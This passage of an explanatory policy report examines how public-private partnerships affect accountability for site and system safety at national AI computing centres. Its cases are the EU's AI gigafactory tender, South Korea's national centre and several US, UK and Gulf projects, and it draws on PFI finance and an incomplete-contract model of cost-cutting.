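# How public-private partnerships affect accountability for safety in national AI projects

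## What a partnership is and what accountability for safety means

A public-private partnership is a long-term arrangement in which a private party finances, builds or runs something for a public purpose and carries part of the risk. Governments have used partnerships for hospitals, schools, housing and street lighting, and several now use them for national AI computing centres. These centres supply compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models, mainly through specialised chips. If someone uses a model trained there to mount a cyberattack, or steals it, the harm can reach people far from the site. Does building through a partly private company make it easier or harder for a government to hold someone accountable for safety?

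The question arises now because AI infrastructure is expensive. When the EU planned its "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites for AI, the Council of the EU considered an estimate of €3–5 billion for each one, and officials gave that sum as the reason for bringing in industry, possibly through a partnership. One part of the tender, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), stays open until February 2027. *Construction begins on South Korea's national AI computing center* (MLex, 2026) reports that South Korea started building its national centre in August 2026. Britain also plans to build more with private partners. *Lessons learned private finance for infrastructure* (2025), written to guide ministers, draws on more than 140 publications by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The new AI centres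 are too young to have a comparable record, so most of the measured evidence comes from roads, schools and nuclear sites.

### How a project company works

The Private Finance Initiative (PFI), the British form of partnership, shows most clearly how a partnership works. A private company builds and maintains a facility, and the public body pays yearly charges to use it. NISTA (2026), the British government's infrastructure authority, describes the parts of this arrangement in its guidance for the officials who manage these contracts.

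A deal starts when its sponsors set up a project company, a separate limited company whose only business is this one contract. The sponsors are the firms and public bodies that own shares in it. The public body signs the main contract with the project company and has no direct contract for the work with the builder or the cleaners. The project company then owes the public body a finished building and, typically, 25 to 30 years of upkeep.

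Sponsors typically supply only 10–15% of a project's money, as shares and shareholder loans, and banks or bondholders lend the rest, according to the British guidance *Project company financial stress* (2026). South Korea's centre looks similar, with 400 billion won of share capital in a 2.5 trillion won plan, or 16%, based on figures in Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* (2026). Sponsors lose their stake before lenders lose anything, which the World Bank sums up as "first in, last out". But the stake is also the most they can lose, because lenders can claim only against the project company and its assets, and sponsors usually have no duty to add money.

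The project company then subcontracts the work through a construction contract with a builder and service contracts with maintenance and cleaning firms. Because it has no direct employees, it also pays a management firm to run its own affairs. Each contract passes risk to the firm that does the work, within limits. A service firm's liability is usually capped at about one year's fee, or two years' fees if the failure ends the contract, and the builder's liability for defects typically ends twelve years after completion. The project company bears any cost above the cap or after the twelfth year.

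Payments from the public body begin once the building passes its completion tests. The public body deducts money when rooms are unusable or services fall short, and the project company itself reports the failures and calculates the deductions. Its loan agreement then fixes the order in which the income goes out:

1. running costs and subcontractors;
2. the lenders, and reserve accounts for future debt payments and major repairs;
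3. interest and repayments on the sponsors' own loans;
4. dividends.

A project company can have little room for unplanned safety repairs. Suppose one owes its lenders £8 million this year and has £9.2 million left after running costs, maintenance and tax. The ratio of cash to debt due is 1.15. The British guidance gives 1.1 as an example of the level below which lenders can stop payments to sponsors, and 1.05 as an example of the level below which they can demand repayment of the whole loan. An unplanned fire-safety repair of £0.5 million would reduce the ratio to about 1.09, and the lenders could stop payments to the sponsors. A repair of £0.9 million would reduce it to about 1.04, and the lenders could demand the whole loan back.

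A company with little capital of its own has a reason to postpone repairs. Its lenders have a reason to watch it closely, since a closed building earns no payments, and they usually hold a step-in right, a contractual right to take over a failing project. NISTA notes that this scrutiny ends early, because companies often repay the main loans two to five years before the contract ends, just when shareholders expect their largest returns. How much of this applies to AI depends on who the customers are. A computing centre can sell to many customers, while a school has only one, so a deduction by one public customer would probably hurt the centre less.

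### Between the ministry and the private firm

The PFI project company is one of several forms of partnership, which differ in who owns the site, who runs it and where the money comes from.

| Form | Who owns the site | Who runs it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct public delivery | The state | Public employees | The taxpayer |
| Government-owned, contractor-run site | The state | A private contractor or university | The taxpayer, through costs and performance fees |
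| PFI project company | Usually the state, with a lease or licence to the company | Subcontractors | The public body, through yearly charges |
| Concession | Usually the state | A private operator, for a fixed term | Mostly the users |
| State-chartered company | The company | The company | Investors and customers, sometimes the state |
| Purely private firm | The firm | The firm | Investors and customers |

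A concession is a contract that gives a private operator the right to run public infrastructure, such as a toll road, and earn income from it. The *Public-Private Partnerships Topic Guide* also includes in-between types such as the affermage, in which the operator runs a utility without financing it and keeps a percentage of what consumers pay. A state-chartered company is a company that the state creates, or grants privileges to, by a special act or charter to pursue a state purpose.

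A government can own a site outright and still have trouble judging the firm that runs it. Under the US procurement rules on *Management and Operating Contracts*, an agency may hire a contractor to operate a government-owned research, production or testing site. The Department of Energy does this at its nuclear sites and laboratories, and GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the department's spending on these contracts at almost $193 billion over fiscal years 2006 to 2016. The government sometimes penalises contractors by cutting their fees. Three times in those years, contractors received half or less of the performance fees on offer because of a major accident and safety and security issues. Yet in August 2026, GAO criticised the department for rating cleanup contractors at its Hanford and Idaho sites "effective" despite poor performance and safety issues, and for never having defined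 what makes a contractor's self-checking system effective (Camden, 2026).

### What it means to hold someone to account

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which "accountability" covers almost anything good about an organisation, and one can test whether a relationship meets it.

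Suppose someone steals a model from a computing centre. The operator must tell a regulator what happened. The regulator asks why the alarm failed and whether anyone had tested it, then reaches a verdict and can fine the operator or restrict its licence. Bovens's definition of accountability requires all of these steps. An operator that publishes a yearly safety report is transparent, and a forum such as a regulator may need that information, but publication alone doesn't oblige anyone to read the report or answer questions about it. Consulting residents before construction is participation rather than accountability, because it happens before the conduct that needs explaining.

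Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office usually cannot enforce its findings, but it reports to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the agency.

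Partnerships make this scheme harder to apply because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a bad result. A PFI building involves a public body, a project company, a management firm, a builder, service firms and lenders. One remedy Bovens lists is to hold the organisation to account as a single actor for the collective result. A project company suits this on paper, since one legal person has signed for everything, but it has few assets beyond the contract, and its directors must by law act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The public body remains accountable for the public service, so citizens still go to it for an explanation, and it has to get the facts from the company.

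The project company is accountable to demanding lenders, who receive regular reports, ask questions and can stop dividends or call in the loan. They do this to protect their loan, and safety concerns them mainly where a failure would cost them money.

### Site safety and system safety

"Safety" covers two things at an AI centre. Site safety means protecting workers, neighbours and users from hazards in the building, its power supply and its equipment. A fire in a data centre's backup batteries is a failure of site safety, as was the 2016 wall collapse at a privately financed school in Edinburgh. System safety means protecting the public from harm that the AI models trained or run on the site cause or enable, including through theft or misuse of the models. If an intruder copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and uses the copy to write malware, system safety has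 failed even if the building is undamaged and no one in it is hurt.

Partnership contracts have long dealt with site safety. NISTA lists compliance with all safety matters for the life of the project among the project company's general duties. It also reminds public bodies that they keep their own statutory duties, including health and safety, when they outsource the daily work. The payment rules help too, because the parties can measure whether a room is warm, clean and fit to use. The parties to a compute contract can measure chips and hours of service in the same way, but the theft of a model would not change those numbers. The harm may also start with a customer's model, and that customer may have no contract with the state.

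Evidence from schools and roads carries over well to site safety, since a data centre is a large building full of heavy electrical equipment, but it is only an analogy for system safety. Nuclear sites are a closer comparison, because an accident there can harm people far away and others want to steal what is inside. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) requires the EU's gigafactories to be able to handle very large models from development to large-scale use, so they will have both site and system safety risks on the same premises.

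### Five questions

Accountability for safety, in either sense, comes down to five questions:

1. **Who sets the safety standard?** It may come from a law, from the contract or from the company's own policy, and the three differ in who can change them.
2. **Who inspects?** PFI relies heavily on the project company's reports about itself, which NISTA warns public bodies not to accept without checking.
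3. **Who pays for harm?** The builder, the insurer, the project company, the state and the victim are all candidates.
4. **Who can see the record?** A lender may receive reports that the public body has no right to see, and the public body may hold papers that no journalist can get.
5. **Who can order a stop?** Somebody needs the power to halt construction, switch off the equipment or end a training run, and needs to be able to use it in time.

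These go slightly beyond Bovens's definition. He treats accountability as a review of past conduct, whereas setting a standard in advance is a form of control. But a forum needs a standard to judge conduct by. Inspection and access to the record give the forum information and a basis for its questions, and payment for harm is clearly a consequence. An order to stop can be either accountability or control. Bovens counts a forum's power to block a decision among the consequences an actor may face, but an engineer who switches off a faulty machine is exercising control without asking anyone to justify their conduct.

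### Weaker than what?

People who say that partnerships weaken accountability often don't say what they are comparing partnerships with. Bovens, Schillemans and ’t Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, found that writers allege both too little and too much accountability without a convincing yardstick for either. Bovens had earlier proposed three tests: whether elected representatives can control those who act for them, whether the arrangement curbs abuse of power, and whether it makes organisations learn. An arrangement can curb abuse of power without giving elected representatives control.

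For national AI projects, it matters whether a partnership is compared with direct public delivery, in which a ministry or public agency builds and runs the centre itself, or with a purely private project. Compared with public delivery, the worry is that a partnership puts a company, its lenders and its commercial secrets between citizens and the people in charge. A purely private project answers to general law, its investors and its customers, and owes the state no explanation beyond what the law demands. A partnership may be more accountable than that, because the state can write inspection rights and safety duties into a contract before it commits any money. The same partnership can make records harder to see than they would be under a ministry and still give the state more power to stop work than it would have over a private firm.

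Which comparison is fairer depends on what would have happened without the partnership. A government that could borrow the money and build the centre itself should compare the partnership with doing that, but one that lacks the money or the engineers may be choosing between a partnership and a private data centre over which it has no contractual say.

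## How today's national AI projects are owned and run

A government can take part in an AI computing centre as a customer, a shareholder or a landlord. A customer can stop paying, a shareholder can vote, and a landlord can write conditions into the lease. The EU has chosen to be a customer of its AI gigafactories, and South Korea is a minority shareholder in its national centre. The United States and Britain mostly offer private developers land, permits and help with electricity. No gigafactory has a signed contract yet and the Korean centre is still under construction, so there are rules and agreements to examine but very little evidence of how the partners behave in practice.

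### The EU as a customer

The legal basis for the gigafactories is Article 12b, which the Council of the EU added to a regulation on supercomputing in January 2026. It allows the EU to pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and participating countries must at least match that. A private consortium pays for the rest, including all the running costs. The 17% applies to chips, storage, networks, their cooling and the software that runs them, but not to the building or general utilities. If the EU and the participating countries each pay 17%, they cover 34% of the computing equipment and a smaller fraction of the whole project.

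The law offers two ways to spend this money. The public side can buy part of the equipment and own it for at least five years, or it can promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with 38 participating countries, first planned to let each bidder choose. By July 2026, when it published the call, it had settled on the purchase of computing time, and EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out how the deal would run:

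1. EuroHPC JU and a winning consortium sign a framework contract, which fixes the general terms for six and a half years, and a first purchase contract.
2. The consortium raises the money and has up to 18 months to get the site running.
3. Once the site passes a technical audit, public payments begin and continue for five years.
4. If the next EU budget allows it, further purchase contracts support an expansion, which the consortium must finish within 12 months and which EuroHPC JU audits again.

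The call covers four medium-sized sites and three large ones. Each medium-sized site must eventually hold the equivalent of 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and each large one 100,000. Jupiter, the most powerful of the EU's existing AI centres, has about 24,000. EuroHPC JU now expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU has firmly committed €1 billion for all seven sites, and another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027.

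If a medium-sized site spends €1 billion on its first computing equipment, the 17% limit would allow the EU to pay €170 million, but the tender also caps the EU's first-phase payment to a site of that size at €100 million. The lower figure applies, so the EU would pay €20 million a year over five years, and participating countries would pay at least as much. If the public share of the computing time matches the public share of the cost, public users get about a fifth of the capacity and commercial customers get the rest.

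Buying computing time instead of equipment protects taxpayers if construction fails, because they pay nothing until the site works. But it also gives up the rights of ownership. If the EU owned a sixth of the chips, it could object as their owner to how the operator guarded them. As a customer, it has only the rights in its contract, and its main sanction would be to stop paying a company that earns most of its income elsewhere. EuroHPC JU chose this limited role deliberately because it wants public authorities to act as a "strategic anchor customer" while industry builds and runs the sites.

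A consortium can bid as a group of firms or through a project company, but it must name both a coordinator, which leads the project and must be a company under EU control, and a hosting entity, which operates the site. EuroHPC JU makes these two fully legally responsible for keeping the site's operation under EU control. This partly addresses Bovens's problem of many hands, because the public side has named parties to question even though chip suppliers, cloud firms, investment funds and publicly owned banks may also be involved. If a project spans several countries, each hosting entity is separately responsible for the EU money it receives, and the members agree among themselves how to divide the other liabilities.

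National governments do not choose the operators of the AI gigafactories they fund. Because EU law restricts subsidies that a member state decides to grant, EuroHPC JU gives governments no role in evaluating or selecting bids, so that no one can attribute the choice to them. It also warned governments against limiting their offer to projects within a single country, because that could give them some control over which consortia they finance. Excluding governments makes the competition fairer, but it also means that a minister whose country pays for a gigafactory can truthfully tell parliament that someone else picked the company running it.

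Eighteen member states signed the joint purchasing agreement, as Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported. Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium-sized ones until February because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. The first contracts are therefore unlikely to come before 2027.

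### The EU's three reserved matters

Article 12b requires a hosting agreement between EuroHPC JU and the coordinator of each site. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary briefing for bidders, the framework contract will serve as that agreement. The Council of the EU requires the agreement to describe who owns and governs the site, allow the EU to scrutinise the site to protect strategic interests, and define the quality of service. The agreement must also oblige the hosting entity to submit an audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time every January. It must list the liability conditions for operating the site only "where appropriate".

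Each gigafactory also has a public governance body. The briefing gives it one representative from the European Commission and one from each national authority that buys computing time. The consortium manages the site independently, but it needs this body's approval in advance for three reserved matters:

1. access agreements with organisations from outside the EU that might raise concerns about its strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
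2. substantial changes to the legal or financial structure or the control of the gigafactory, such as a new ultimate owner, a move of critical assets out of the EU or a major refinancing;
3. a significant change in the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

The list of decisions that need approval does not include safety. Under this list, the consortium would need approval to sell the site to an investment fund outside the EU, but not to let an EU company train a model there that could write working malware, or to halve the number of guards on the night shift. Someone could argue that the word "security" in the first item covers dangerous models, but that item applies only to customers from outside the EU.

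The body has some softer powers. It will monitor what types of users the site serves and how the operator screens them, and it can suggest further measures to enforce the access rules. According to the briefing, it can also ask about planned changes to the contractor's finances and its technical or organisational situation. A cut in security staff might count as an organisational change, so the body could at least learn of it. Being able to ask and learn about such changes comes close to Bovens's idea of a forum, but the body would need some other contractual or legal power to impose a consequence.

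A committee of officials may be the wrong group to judge fire doors or AI models. Specialist regulators judge safety at other industrial sites, and adding safety as a fourth reserved matter could make it less clear what they are responsible for. This is a reasonable defence of leaving safety out, as long as the tender's other terms and the general law cover the same risks.

### Safety duties elsewhere in the tender

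For site safety, bidders must describe how they will detect and put out fires, separate the computing halls, and keep the site running on batteries and generators for 48 to 72 hours without the grid. They must also document the risk of floods, wildfires and earthquakes. EuroHPC JU asks for the fire and backup plans under a criterion on power supply, which is worth 8 of the 100 technical points. National fire, building and labour law also applies, as it would to a purely private data centre.

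The public side has the most leverage at the technical audit before opening, because the first payment depends on it. The specifications describe the audit as a check that the site has its chips, is configured and is ready to operate. If the auditors also tested alarms and access controls, the consortium would have a strong financial reason to make sure they worked.

The tender's most detailed system safety requirements concern theft. The operator must prevent data leaks and unauthorised access at the infrastructure level, which should include the theft of model weights from the site's machines. Bidders must describe their encryption, key management and information security management system. Sites that take on sensitive work, such as defence research, must add stronger physical protection and comply with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which would probably cover large data centre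 operators anyway. However, the extra physical protection depends on the type of work, and an ordinary commercial customer's model could be just as dangerous if stolen.

Operators must also screen everyone who asks for access to any part of the site, including capacity that a large cloud company rents and resells to its own customers. The specifications tie this screening to the EU's security and public order, and they single out customers from outside the EU. This should catch a company that works for a hostile government. It will catch a careless European developer only if operators also ask what customers plan to build, and the specifications leave operators to propose the screening procedure.

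Reselling makes this harder because it lengthens the chain of contracts. Large foreign cloud companies can become anchor customers, meaning customers that rent enough capacity to make the site viable, and can keep control over the services they sell from it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the firms with enough demand to fill the sites are probably the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. This objection is about economic independence rather than safety, and an American cloud company may well have better security than a new European operator. The safety problem is that a developer may deal only with the cloud company, which deals with the consortium, which deals with EuroHPC JU. The screening duty applies along the whole chain, but the consortium will depend on the cloud company to tell it who the developer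 is.

Besides screening, the EU has promised on its Digital Skills and Jobs Platform that AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics. The tender supports this promise mainly by requiring each project to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. But the Act's duties for powerful models fall mainly on the company that offers the model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A firm that only rents out chips usually isn't that company. If a customer trained a model in a gigafactory and sold it only in Asia, those duties probably wouldn't apply to the customer, even if the site itself complied with the Act.

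An operator that sells finished AI services can't claim that it only rented out the machines, because it also supplies the model. EuroHPC JU will buy some of its computing time in this form, with ready-made models, safety filters and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. Public buyers of these services could ask for test results and refuse any that fail.

The scoring gives bidders a modest reason to exceed the minimum on security. Security is part of a criterion that also covers user support and other aspects of service, and that criterion is worth 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40% of the first stage of evaluation, so the criterion can contribute at most 6 of that stage's 100 points, compared with 40 for financial feasibility. A bid needs at least 9 of the 15 points to stay in the competition, which prevents a consortium from winning on price with very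 poor security. But the minimum applies to the combined criterion, so good user support could partly make up for weaker security.

The European gigafactories will probably depend on American chips, and according to the briefing for bidders, operators that buy US processors must comply with any US restrictions on their use. Under the plan presented there, operators also could not transfer the processors elsewhere without the agreement of EuroHPC JU and the other public buyers. These conditions would be stricter than those on many of the models that customers train on the chips.

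### South Korea as a minority shareholder

South Korea first planned a project company with 51% public ownership for its national centre, but nobody bid in either of the two tenders that the Ministry of Science and ICT held in 2025. A private bidder would have supplied almost half of the share capital without gaining control. The terms also set a quota for Korean-made AI chips, which customers might not have wanted, and included a put option, a right for the public side to make the private shareholders buy its shares.

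For the third tender the ministry cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped the put option and the quota. The only bidder was a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company. The ministry reviewed the consortium's technical plan and ability to raise money, and confirmed the deal in May 2026. Because two tenders had failed and no one else had bid, the ministry was in a weak position to insist on demanding terms, including on safety.

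According to Asia Business Daily, the project company's share capital consists of 116 billion won of public money (29%) and 284 billion won of private money (71%). A 51% stake would have required 204 billion won from the state, so the smaller stake saved it 88 billion won but left it without a majority.

The public shareholders could normally have chosen directors and approved the accounts on their own with 51% of the shares, but not with 29%. Under Korea's Commercial Act, changing a company's articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than a third can block a change. A 29% shareholder can't do that alone if everyone votes. It still has lesser rights, such as the right to inspect the account books, which Korean law gives to holders of 3% or more. Public ownership below 30% probably also keeps the company outside the disclosure rules for public institutions.

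The public side may have slightly more voting power than its 29% share. South Jeolla Province was a member of the winning consortium, along with a local development company, and the published split doesn't show whether the province's shares count as public or private. If they count as private and the province votes with the ministry, together they might reach the third needed to block a change to the articles.

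The ministry and the consortium signed an implementation agreement, which names the operator and sets the project plan, and a shareholders' agreement, which covers the company's capital and how it is run. A shareholders' agreement can give a minority more power than its votes would, for example through board seats or reserved matters (decisions that need its consent). The terms are undisclosed, so the public doesn't know how many directors the state appoints, which decisions need its consent, who must add money if costs rise, or how the state could sell its shares. Any safety terms and any power to suspend the centre's work are also undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state has strong rights at the centre or almost none.

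A separate concern is that the project company may buy from its own shareholders. The consortium includes a construction company (Samsung C&T), a chip maker (Samsung Electronics) and several firms that sell cloud services. These shareholders bring expertise and stand to lose money if the centre fails. But if a builder that owns shares leaves a defect in the cooling system, directors from the builder's own group would have to decide how hard to pursue it. The EU's Article 12b requires stronger conflict-of-interest safeguards when a supplier belongs to the consortium. It is unknown whether the Korean agreements contain similar safeguards.

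*South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) reports that the project company, the Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), launched in June and that its site has a confirmed power supply of 40 megawatts. The centre should have 15,000 advanced chips by 2028. KOACC plans to offer some computing earlier, in 2027, from an existing data centre owned by Samsung SDS, one of its shareholders. Any safety terms for the new site will protect these first users only if the partners extend them to the Samsung SDS data centre.

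The Ministry of Science and ICT also enforces Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026 and puts safety duties on developers of the largest models. The ministry promotes the centre, is a party to its founding agreements and regulates some of its likely customers. This conflict of interest would still have existed if the government had delivered the centre directly, and would probably have been sharper, because the ministry would also have been running the centre.

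The final deal gives the state less control than the first two tenders would have. But no company would accept those earlier terms, so the realistic alternatives were a centre that the state paid for itself or a private one in which it had no shares. A 29% stake is better than none, provided that the ministry obtained useful rights in the shareholders' agreement.

### The United States as promoter and landlord

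No American public body owns shares in Stargate, the best-known American project. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced it in January 2025 as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in computing centres for OpenAI. President Trump presented it at the White House. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took responsibility for its finances and OpenAI for its operations. The other initial investors were the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, which was the only government linked to the shareholders.

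OpenAI announced Stargate without mentioning federal shares or special public rights over the company. It later used the name for its computing projects more broadly, including sites that others own and build. Legally, Stargate is a private venture with political support, and it is a useful comparison for the European and Korean projects. Federal and state law apply to it, but the government has no contract through which it could ask for more than the law requires.

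The Genesis Mission is much closer to public delivery. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories into one platform, where researchers can train and use AI models for science. Private firms take part through instruments such as cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and facilities with a firm but can't give it money.

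The order makes the Secretary of Energy, who answers to the president and Congress, responsible for the platform's security. The department has to set rules for outside partners on data access, cybersecurity, classified information and export controls. These rules mostly concern theft and leaks. But private contractors and universities run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, so it will depend partly on the kind of contractor self-checking that GAO criticised at the department's cleanup sites.

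The government's power over private data centres on federal land comes from the lease. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the departments that manage federal land and military bases to make sites available for large data centres. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for the first round: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Private developers are to build and run the data centres.

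A lease could impose safety duties that general law doesn't. President Biden tried this in January 2025, days before he left office, with an order on AI infrastructure that tied the use of federal sites to security standards and to evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. Trump's July order revoked it. Agencies can still negotiate such terms site by site, though no presidential order now directs them to, and a developer that wants land with a power connection has a reason to agree.

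### Britain's growth zones and a Gulf campus

Britain's AI Growth Zones are areas where the government helps data centre developers get planning permission and a grid connection. The government named the first in January 2025, at Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, and later added zones in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. Private developers generally own and run the data centres. Culham is closer to a partnership, because the land belongs to a public body and the government sought a private partner to build a data centre there, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity.

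In most zones, the state's main powers are the ones it has over any large building. A planning authority can attach conditions about noise, traffic or water, and the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, can inspect the site. Neither is responsible for checking what a customer's model can do. The government could ask developers for more in exchange for its help with electricity, since a quick grid connection is valuable to them, but it would have to ask before they were connected.

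Companies in the Gulf are often closely tied to the state. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing centre on a larger campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank were also partners. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the country's national security adviser, so an Emirati official with safety questions for the builder would have had to put them to a company led by one of the most powerful people in the government.

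The United States also has some power over this project, because advanced American chips need an export licence. It can demand protection against theft and diversion before approving a shipment, and it can refuse the next one if the operator breaks the terms. Refusal is a real sanction while the campus is still growing, but a weaker one once the chips are in place. The export controls serve American security, which overlaps only partly with the safety of people living in the Emirates.

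### The projects against the five questions

The table applies the five questions to each project. "Unknown" marks terms that the parties have not settled or that public announcements leave out.

| Project | Who sets the safety standard? | Who inspects? | Who pays for harm? | Who can see the record? | Who can order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | EU and national law, plus security terms in the tender | Technical auditors before opening; governance body monitors users; regulators under general law | Unknown until the parties sign the hosting agreements | EuroHPC JU receives a yearly audit report; wider access unknown | Governance body can refuse the three reserved matters; contractual power to stop unsafe work unknown |
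| Korea's national centre | General law, including the AI Basic Act; contract terms unknown | Regulators under general law; contractual inspection unknown | Unknown | Shareholders can inspect the accounts; access to safety records unknown | State cannot outvote the private shareholders; any veto unknown |
| Stargate (US) | General law and the companies themselves | Regulators under general law | The companies, under general law; division between them unknown | The companies; no special public right announced | The companies, or regulators and courts under general law |
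| Genesis Mission | Department of Energy | Department of Energy, partly through its laboratory contractors | Unknown for private partners | Department of Energy; public access unknown | Department of Energy, on its own platform |
| Data centres on US federal land | General law; lease terms unknown | Regulators under general law; landlord's rights unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Regulators under general law; landlord's power unknown |
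| Britain's AI Growth Zones | General law and planning conditions | Planning authorities and the workplace regulator, for site safety | Developers, under general law; any public share unknown | Planning files are public; agreements with developers unknown | Regulators, for site hazards; any power over models unknown |
| Stargate UAE | Emirati law and US export conditions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Emirati state; the US can withhold further chips |

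## What the contract requires and rewards

A partnership's safety standard comes partly from the law and partly from the contract. A contract for a computing centre can specify the number of chips, the hours of service and the type of fire alarm. But it can't specify every decision the operator will make over many years, such as how many guards work on a quiet night or how quickly engineers install a security update. An operator paid a fixed amount keeps whatever it saves on those decisions.

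Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves out some future events or aspects of quality because nobody can foresee them or no court could check them. Whoever controls the site decides anything the contract doesn't cover. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used this idea to work out when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor.

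### A model of cost-cutting

In the model, one manager runs a facility such as a prison, either as a public employee or as a private contractor who controls it. The manager can put effort *e* into finding cheaper ways to run the facility and effort *i* into finding ways to improve it. The value of the service to society, B, and its running cost, C, are then:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the value and cost of the basic service in the contract. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but reduces quality, a loss to society of b(e). β(i) is the value of the improvements, minus any extra running costs. The manager bears the cost of the effort, e + i. Neither the cuts nor the improvements breach the contract.

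Society gains from more effort until the last unit brings a benefit of 1, which is what that unit costs. In the conditions below, c′(e) is the extra saving from the last unit of effort, b′(e) is the extra damage and β′(i) is the extra improvement.

| | Cost-cutting effort | Improvement effort |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
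| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

In the model, the contractor ignores the damage when deciding how much to cut costs, because it controls the facility and can make a cut without asking anyone, keep the saving and leave the public with the harm. To earn anything from an improvement, it has to persuade the government to pay extra, and under the model's assumptions the two sides split the gain equally.

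A public employee needs the government's approval for any change, so the two sides consider any damage it would do when they negotiate. But the employee also has less reason to look for savings or improvements. How much less depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how hard the employee is to replace. If λ is 0.5, the government could get half the benefit of the employee's ideas by hiring someone else to carry them out. The employee can bargain only over the other half and gets half of that, a quarter of the total.

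Suppose the facility is a computing centre and the figures are in thousands of euros. The saving is c(e) = 20√e. One way to save is to replace experienced guards with cheaper ones, which does a lot of damage, b(e) = 16√e. Another is to move visitor records from paper to a computer system, which does little damage, b(e) = 2√e. Hart and colleagues assume that each extra unit of effort does at least as much damage as the one before. This example drops that assumption and uses square roots to keep the arithmetic simple. The net value is the saving minus the damage and the effort, and λ is 0.5.

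| Cut | Who decides | Effort | Saving | Damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper guards | Best for society | 4 | 40 | 32 | 4 |
| | Private contractor | 100 | 200 | 160 | −60 |
| | Public employee | 0.25 | 10 | 8 | 1.75 |
| Computerised records | Best for society | 81 | 180 | 18 | 81 |
| | Private contractor | 100 | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| | Public employee | 5.1 | 45 | 4.5 | 35.4 |

The contractor doesn't take the damage into account, so in both cases it chooses an effort of 100, the only value of e at which 10/√e = 1. With computerised records, this is close to the best choice, and the contractor does more than twice as well as the employee. With cheaper guards, the contractor gains 100 while the public loses 160. That loss could be a risk that nobody notices. For example, if the theft of a model would do €40 million of harm, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of a theft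 costs the public €160,000 on average.

Competition for the contract can hide the problem. Bidders who expect to gain €100,000 from cheaper guards can lower their price by up to that amount, so the government may pay €100,000 less for a service worth €160,000 less. Even if officials foresee this, they may be unable to write a court-enforceable clause to prevent it.

A contractor has an advantage in finding safety improvements. If β(i) = 12√i, the best possible net gain from improvements is 36. The contractor achieves 27 and the employee 15.75. This lead of 11.25 is too small to make up for the damage from cheaper guards, but it would add to the contractor's lead in the computerised records case.

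In the model, a contractor always runs the service more cheaply, but the quality may be better or worse. Public control is better when the harm cost cuts do to quality nearly cancels the savings, as long as improvements matter little or public employees are hard to replace. Contracting is better when cost cuts do little harm, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives.

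These results assume an honest government that wants the best for society. Hart and colleagues point out that a corrupt politician may privatise too much, because a private owner can afford a larger bribe, while a politician who wants the support of public sector unions may privatise too little. The model also leaves out professional pride, which might stop a guard or an engineer from cutting corners under either arrangement.

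They are also too generous to contractors at a computing centre in assuming that no cut does more damage than it saves. The theft of one powerful model could cost the public far more than a year's wages for guards. In that case, the public would lose even more than in the example, unless the government noticed the cut in time and paid the contractor to reverse it.

### Prisons, weapons and foreign policy

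Hart and colleagues applied the model to American prisons. In the mid-1990s private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner than public ones, mainly because they paid their guards less. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards, and governments copied many of them into contracts. The standards were precise about meals, but for most other matters they only required a prison to have written rules, and they barely covered the quality of guards.

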